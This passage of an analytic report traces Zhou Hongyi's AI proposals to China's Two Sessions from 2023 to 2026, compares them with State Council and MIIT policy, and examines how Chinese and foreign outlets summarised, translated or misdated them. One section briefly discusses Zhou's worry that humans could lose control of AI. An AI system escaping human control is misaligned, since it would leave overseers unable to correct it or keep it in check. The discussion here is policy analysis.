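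The State Council (2025) set out the details in its opinions on the initiative, published in August 2025. It based the programme on China's abundant data, complete industrial system and wide range of uses for AI, which is very close to Zhou's list of advantages. MIIT's manufacturing plan followed in January 2026. All three of Zhou's requests have counterparts in these documents.

| Zhou's request in 2024 | State Council, August 2025 | MIIT, January 2026 |
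|---|---|---|
| Government bodies and state-owned firms open up uses | Better guidelines and incentives for opening up uses; support through government procurement | Central state-owned firms provide large-scale uses; 500 typical uses to spread by 2027 |
| Companies turn data platforms into knowledge platforms | All industries produce more "reusable expert knowledge" | Companies appoint chief data officers; 100 high-quality industrial datasets by 2027 |
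| Companies join models to business systems | Qualified companies build AI into their business processes | Manufacturers embed large models in core production; 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027 |

This agreement does not show that Zhou influenced the policy. His proposals became public at about the same time as the initiative, and officials must have drafted the Work Report before that. In February 2024 the regulator of state-owned companies had already said it would push the largest of them to include AI in their overall planning, China Daily reported. Other CPPCC members wanted much the same thing. Qian Feng, an engineering professor, asked for closer integration of AI and manufacturing, and told policymakers to begin with what manufacturers need. The policy could even have influenced Zhou's proposals, since the CPPCC gives its members suggested topics in advance.

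The State Council also went well beyond Zhou's requests. It wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and its programme covers science, consumer goods, public services and government as well as industry. It also promised support for basic AI theory, new model architectures and AI chips, which is closer to what Liu had wanted, so it didn't really choose between the two men's priorities.

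### From small models to computing power

Lv and Zhu report in *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power* that by the 2026 session Zhou was asking for more computing power for inference, which means running a trained model. He wanted national coordination of computing for inference, with detailed planning by region, and clusters of fast-responding machines near industrial centres. He also wanted the state to encourage Chinese companies to develop chips specifically for inference.

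This is quite a change from November 2024, when he told Ren and Yang that specialized models would spare China from competing on computing power. The main reason is AI agents. A chatbot may answer a question with one call to the model, but an agent calls it repeatedly as it plans, uses tools and checks its work. Suppose the pump factory's agent needs 20 calls to diagnose a fault and prepare the repair. If each call is the same length, a model with 10 billion parameters will do twice as much calculation over the whole job as a model with 100 billion parameters does in a single call. Small models still save money, but heavy use can cancel the savings, and Zhou expects "billions of intelligent agents".

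Agents also changed his idea of specialization. In 2024 he wanted companies to customize the model itself through training. In China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026), he says that agents, guided by people who know both AI and the business, turn a general model's abilities into "specialized intelligence". The pump factory might then leave the model unchanged and give an agent access to its repair records and parts system. The number of parameters would matter less to the factory, but good records and working connections would matter as much as before.

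Zhou placed agents within a "six forces model" of electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent, security and productivity. He also repeated his call for the state to support companies with both security and AI skills, this time to build agents that handle software vulnerabilities and trace attacks.

His most practical request in 2026 was for public platforms to help smaller firms, which face high technical barriers and lack people who understand both AI and their industry. He wanted government departments to lead the creation of these platforms, where firms could build agents cheaply using ready-made models and industry tools. A small supplier of pump parts, for example, could get its software this way but would still have to document what its mechanics know.

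## How the press reported the proposals

The text of the proposals was not public, so readers in March 2024 depended on reporters' summaries, which differed a good deal in what they covered. Lv's article for Yicai gave the impression that Zhou was mainly concerned with the size of models. The account by Xu, Ji and colleagues in the trade newspaper China Electronics News covered security at length but not model size. Shanghai Daily's *Policymakers make AI development proposals at Two Sessions*, among the earliest reports, gave him two short paragraphs.

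| Report | Opening subject | Zhou's requests, as reported | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Daily, opening day (4 March) | The range of AI proposals from technology executives | Model security; varied uses of AI | All detail of the requests |
| Cui in China Daily, 5 March | AI security | Security standards and evaluations | State support for firms; industry and infrastructure proposals |
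| Lv in Yicai, 5 March | Lei Jun on AI education | Smaller models for some fields; models joined to business processes | Content of the security proposal |
| China Electronics News, 5 March | Technology and economic growth | Standards, evaluations and support for firms with both security and AI skills | Industry and infrastructure proposals |
| China Daily website, 7 March | Subjects of all three proposals | Models in industry; encouragement for firms to improve security and AI skills | Standards and evaluations |
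| Yu in ChinaTalk, later in March | The AI+ initiative | Three requests on industry; standards; work with firms that have both skills | Infrastructure proposal |

Each of China Daily's two reports contains requests that the other lacks. The headline and first sentence of Cui's article are about security, but five of its twelve paragraphs are about competition with the United States.

*China's 'two sessions' 2024* (Lv and Jiang, 2024), an article in the South China Morning Post, covers Lei Jun, the chief executive of the phone maker Xiaomi, first. A longer round-up in the same newspaper after the sessions doesn't mention Zhou, but it reports more specific ideas about regulation from other participants. Lou Xiangping, who heads China Mobile's branch in Henan province, wanted to hold the operators of chatbot services responsible for mishaps. Zhang Yi, a lawyer and CPPCC member, wanted clear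 limits on what is illegal, with room for companies to experiment. None of the reporters who covered Zhou recorded his view on who should be responsible when a model fails.

Both newspapers' headlines also exaggerated the speakers' power. Shanghai Daily called them "policymakers" and the South China Morning Post called them "lawmakers", but Zhou and the other CPPCC members among them could only advise.

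### What belongs to the proposals

Cui's article is the easiest to misread, because the remarks about Sora, GPT-4 and OpenAI's military policy come from an interview, not a proposal. The warning about deepfakes is also a quotation from Zhou. Zhou said the Pentagon had increased its cooperation with OpenAI, which later dropped its ban on military use. Cui printed this without dates or a comment from OpenAI.

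The request for standards and evaluations is the best documented. Cui attributes it directly to Zhou's proposal, and it also appears in China Electronics News, where an editor's note describes the entries as the core content of members' suggestions and proposals. The same item includes the request to support firms with both security and AI skills.

Other points appear in only one reporter's account. Only Yu lists the three requests on industry as parts of a proposal, and only Lv attributes the figures of 10 billion and 100 billion parameters to the proposals. Yu presents Zhou's criticism of security "add-ons" as a comment, so it may not have been in the formal text.

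Rivalry with the United States is harder to place. Three reports contain what looks like the same talking point, but Zhou draws a different conclusion in each:

- In Cui's interview, AI is a competition between nations, so China must "plan ahead" to lead in AI development because the country's fate depends on it.
- In Yu's summary of the proposal, general-purpose models are a contest of "national destiny", so China should take early precautions and pay close attention to their security.
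- In a China News Service interview that 360 Security Technology reposted, the contest is no longer purely technological, and China should attend to security early to avoid being constrained in international competition.

The Chinese version uses 未雨绸缪, an idiom for preparing before trouble arrives, which could be translated as either "plan ahead" or "take early precautions". Zhou may have made the point differently in different conversations, or Cui may have shifted its emphasis in translation. If Yu is right that the proposal itself contained this argument, national rivalry was one of Zhou's formal reasons for wanting secure models, although Sora and the Pentagon were not among those reasons.

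### Ethics, human security or a threat to humanity

The reports differed most in how they named the third of Zhou's three kinds of risk. Cui's article called it "ethics". Two days later, China Daily's website called it "human security". Yu also translates it as "human security", but introduces the passage by saying that Zhou points to a potential "existential threat to humanity".

A regulator might respond differently to each of these terms. "Ethics" might suggest reviewing a model for bias or invasions of privacy. "Human security" is also misleading in English, because it is an established term in international politics for protecting people from dangers such as hunger and violence. An existential threat is a threat of human extinction or something comparably bad.

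Yu's translation of Zhou's explanation is more useful than any of the labels. In it, Zhou worries about losing control, which could lead to extinction but need not, and he doesn't mention extinction. Yu's introduction therefore goes further than Zhou's explanation.

The original Chinese label is uncertain because neither China Electronics News nor 360's excerpts include the list. It was probably 人类安全, in which 人类 means humankind. If so, "the security of humanity" would be a better translation than "human security", and Yu's introduction would be closer to the label's meaning than "ethics" is.

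But "ethics" was not necessarily a mistake. Zhou told China Electronics News that model companies didn't understand content, data and network security or 科技伦理, the ethics of science and technology. The first three fit his technical and content categories, which leaves ethics in the place of the third risk. He may have used the broader, more familiar term with some reporters. 360 also kept "ethics" when it reposted Cui's article, so it evidently didn't object to the word.

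China Daily's website could also easily have misled English readers by referring to recent breakthroughs in "artificial general intelligence (AGI)", as if Zhou were announcing that AGI had arrived. His proposal was about the security of general-purpose models that already existed. The Chinese word 通用 ("general-purpose") appears both in the term for those models and in the usual term for AGI.

### A 2023 plan in a 2024 article

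The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, published an account of the 2024 session that doesn't match the others. In *What's Next After the Two Sessions for AI in China*, Xu and Castro (2024) credit Zhou with a two-part plan for developing AI models. Large technology companies would work with key research institutions, as Microsoft did with OpenAI, and the country would establish several national open-source models through a long-term project.

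Zhou proposed this in 2023, not 2024. In an interview published on 2 March 2023, he described to the China Securities Journal the same pairing of companies and research institutions, comparison with Microsoft and OpenAI, and long-term, national open-source projects. Ma (2023) reported the partnership idea four days later in *Entrepreneurs' proposals and suggestions for 2023 two sessions*. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* (2023) has an English translation of both parts of the proposal that is very close to Xu and Castro's wording.

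An undated Jiemian report describes a similar plan and could be mistaken for coverage of the 2024 meetings, but it is from 2023. It includes a request for online software services to help small businesses, which was one of Zhou's three subjects in 2023, along with large models and the digital security of cities, but not in 2024. Two other details fit either year. The report says the meetings would start on 4 March, the date the CPPCC opened in both years, and it calls Zhou a member of the 14th National Committee, which he was in both.

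Xu and Castro almost certainly reported a 2023 proposal as new. Zhou could have repeated it at the 2024 session, but none of the other 2024 reports mentions it, and it doesn't fit the subjects of his 2024 proposals. Jiemian is unlikely to have been their only source, since its report lacks the comparison with Microsoft and OpenAI.

The mistake hides how Zhou's priorities changed. His 2023 plan was about building leading models, and his security proposal that year concerned cities. By 2024 he was asking for standards for the models themselves and for ways to use them in industry. Xu and Castro present him as an example of wanting to catch up with OpenAI, and reduce his views on safety to a sentence about companies and local governments paying attention to possible risks.

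In March 2023, Zhou thought China could follow the leaders fairly closely within two or three years, according to a China National Radio report reposted by Huanqiu. His 2024 forecast was shorter, at one to two years, but covered the same period, from early 2025 to early 2026.

The 2023 interview also helps explain the 2024 infrastructure proposal. Zhou told the China Securities Journal that many organisations bought security hardware and software but couldn't afford to operate them properly. He wanted cities to set up digital security service centres that would pool data, experts, analysis and technical capabilities. Provinces, cities, counties and industrial parks would include these centres in their development plans, partly to stimulate domestic demand.

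360 had already built such centres, and Zhou said they would enlarge the digital-security market. The 2024 title, "digital security public service infrastructure", would describe them well, which makes it more likely that he was again asking for shared services run by or for cities, though he may have changed the details.

### The excerpts 360 chose

360 Security Technology's forum post carried excerpts from China Daily, China Youth Daily and China News Service. The company copied the last five paragraphs of Cui's article word for word and dropped the first seven. The post therefore included the deepfake warning and the request for standards, but not the references to Sora, GPT-4 or the Pentagon.

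360 may have cut Cui's article for length, or because the later paragraphs were closer to the proposal and to 360's business. It does not seem to have been hiding its founder's admission that China was behind, since the China Youth Daily excerpt in the same post says Chinese companies should keep "following and catching up" on general-purpose models, and the China News Service excerpt refers to international competition.

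In the post's introduction, 360 says that technology companies should lead the development of "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), Xi Jinping's slogan for economic growth based on advanced technology. The company attributes this view to Zhou's interviews with the three outlets and others, though the phrase doesn't appear in Cui's article. The slogan was central to the government's message that year, and China Electronics News also used it as the theme of its round-up. By opening with it, 360 presented Zhou's recommendations as support for existing policy.

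The post, 360's own selection of the proposals, leaves out Zhou's request for government support for firms with both security and AI skills. That request would have helped the company most directly.

### Who questioned the proposals

Yu's remark that Zhou was "perhaps" being self-serving is the only criticism of him in these reports. None of the reporters quoted a rival, an independent researcher or an official on whether his ideas would work. They also didn't compare his request for standards with the rules already in force, although the South China Morning Post reported in its round-up that China required approval for public AI services and had approved more than 40 models, about a fifth of the country's total.

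State ownership probably explains some of this. China Daily belongs to the Communist Party's propaganda department, and Yicai is part of a state-owned media group in Shanghai. The industry ministry supervises China Electronics News and could have had to answer Zhou's security proposal. During the Two Sessions such outlets are expected to show members contributing useful ideas, which leaves little room for questioning their merit. China Daily was also helping to publicise the CPPCC while covering it. The CPPCC's English website reran Cui's article, and the site's footer says that China Daily presents it.

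That doesn't make the reports unreliable on basic facts. A state newspaper has little reason to invent a request for security standards, and Zhou could have objected if it had. Ownership doesn't explain the clearest factual error either, since an American think tank made it. The greater risk is that readers will treat matching reports as independent confirmation. Zhou was the source for the interviews, and journalists may have written their summaries from material that he or his company supplied. The similar wording in Yu's account and the China News Service interview suggests this, though no such handout has been found. If one existed, several reports that agree about a proposal could all be based on a single account by people who wanted it adopted.
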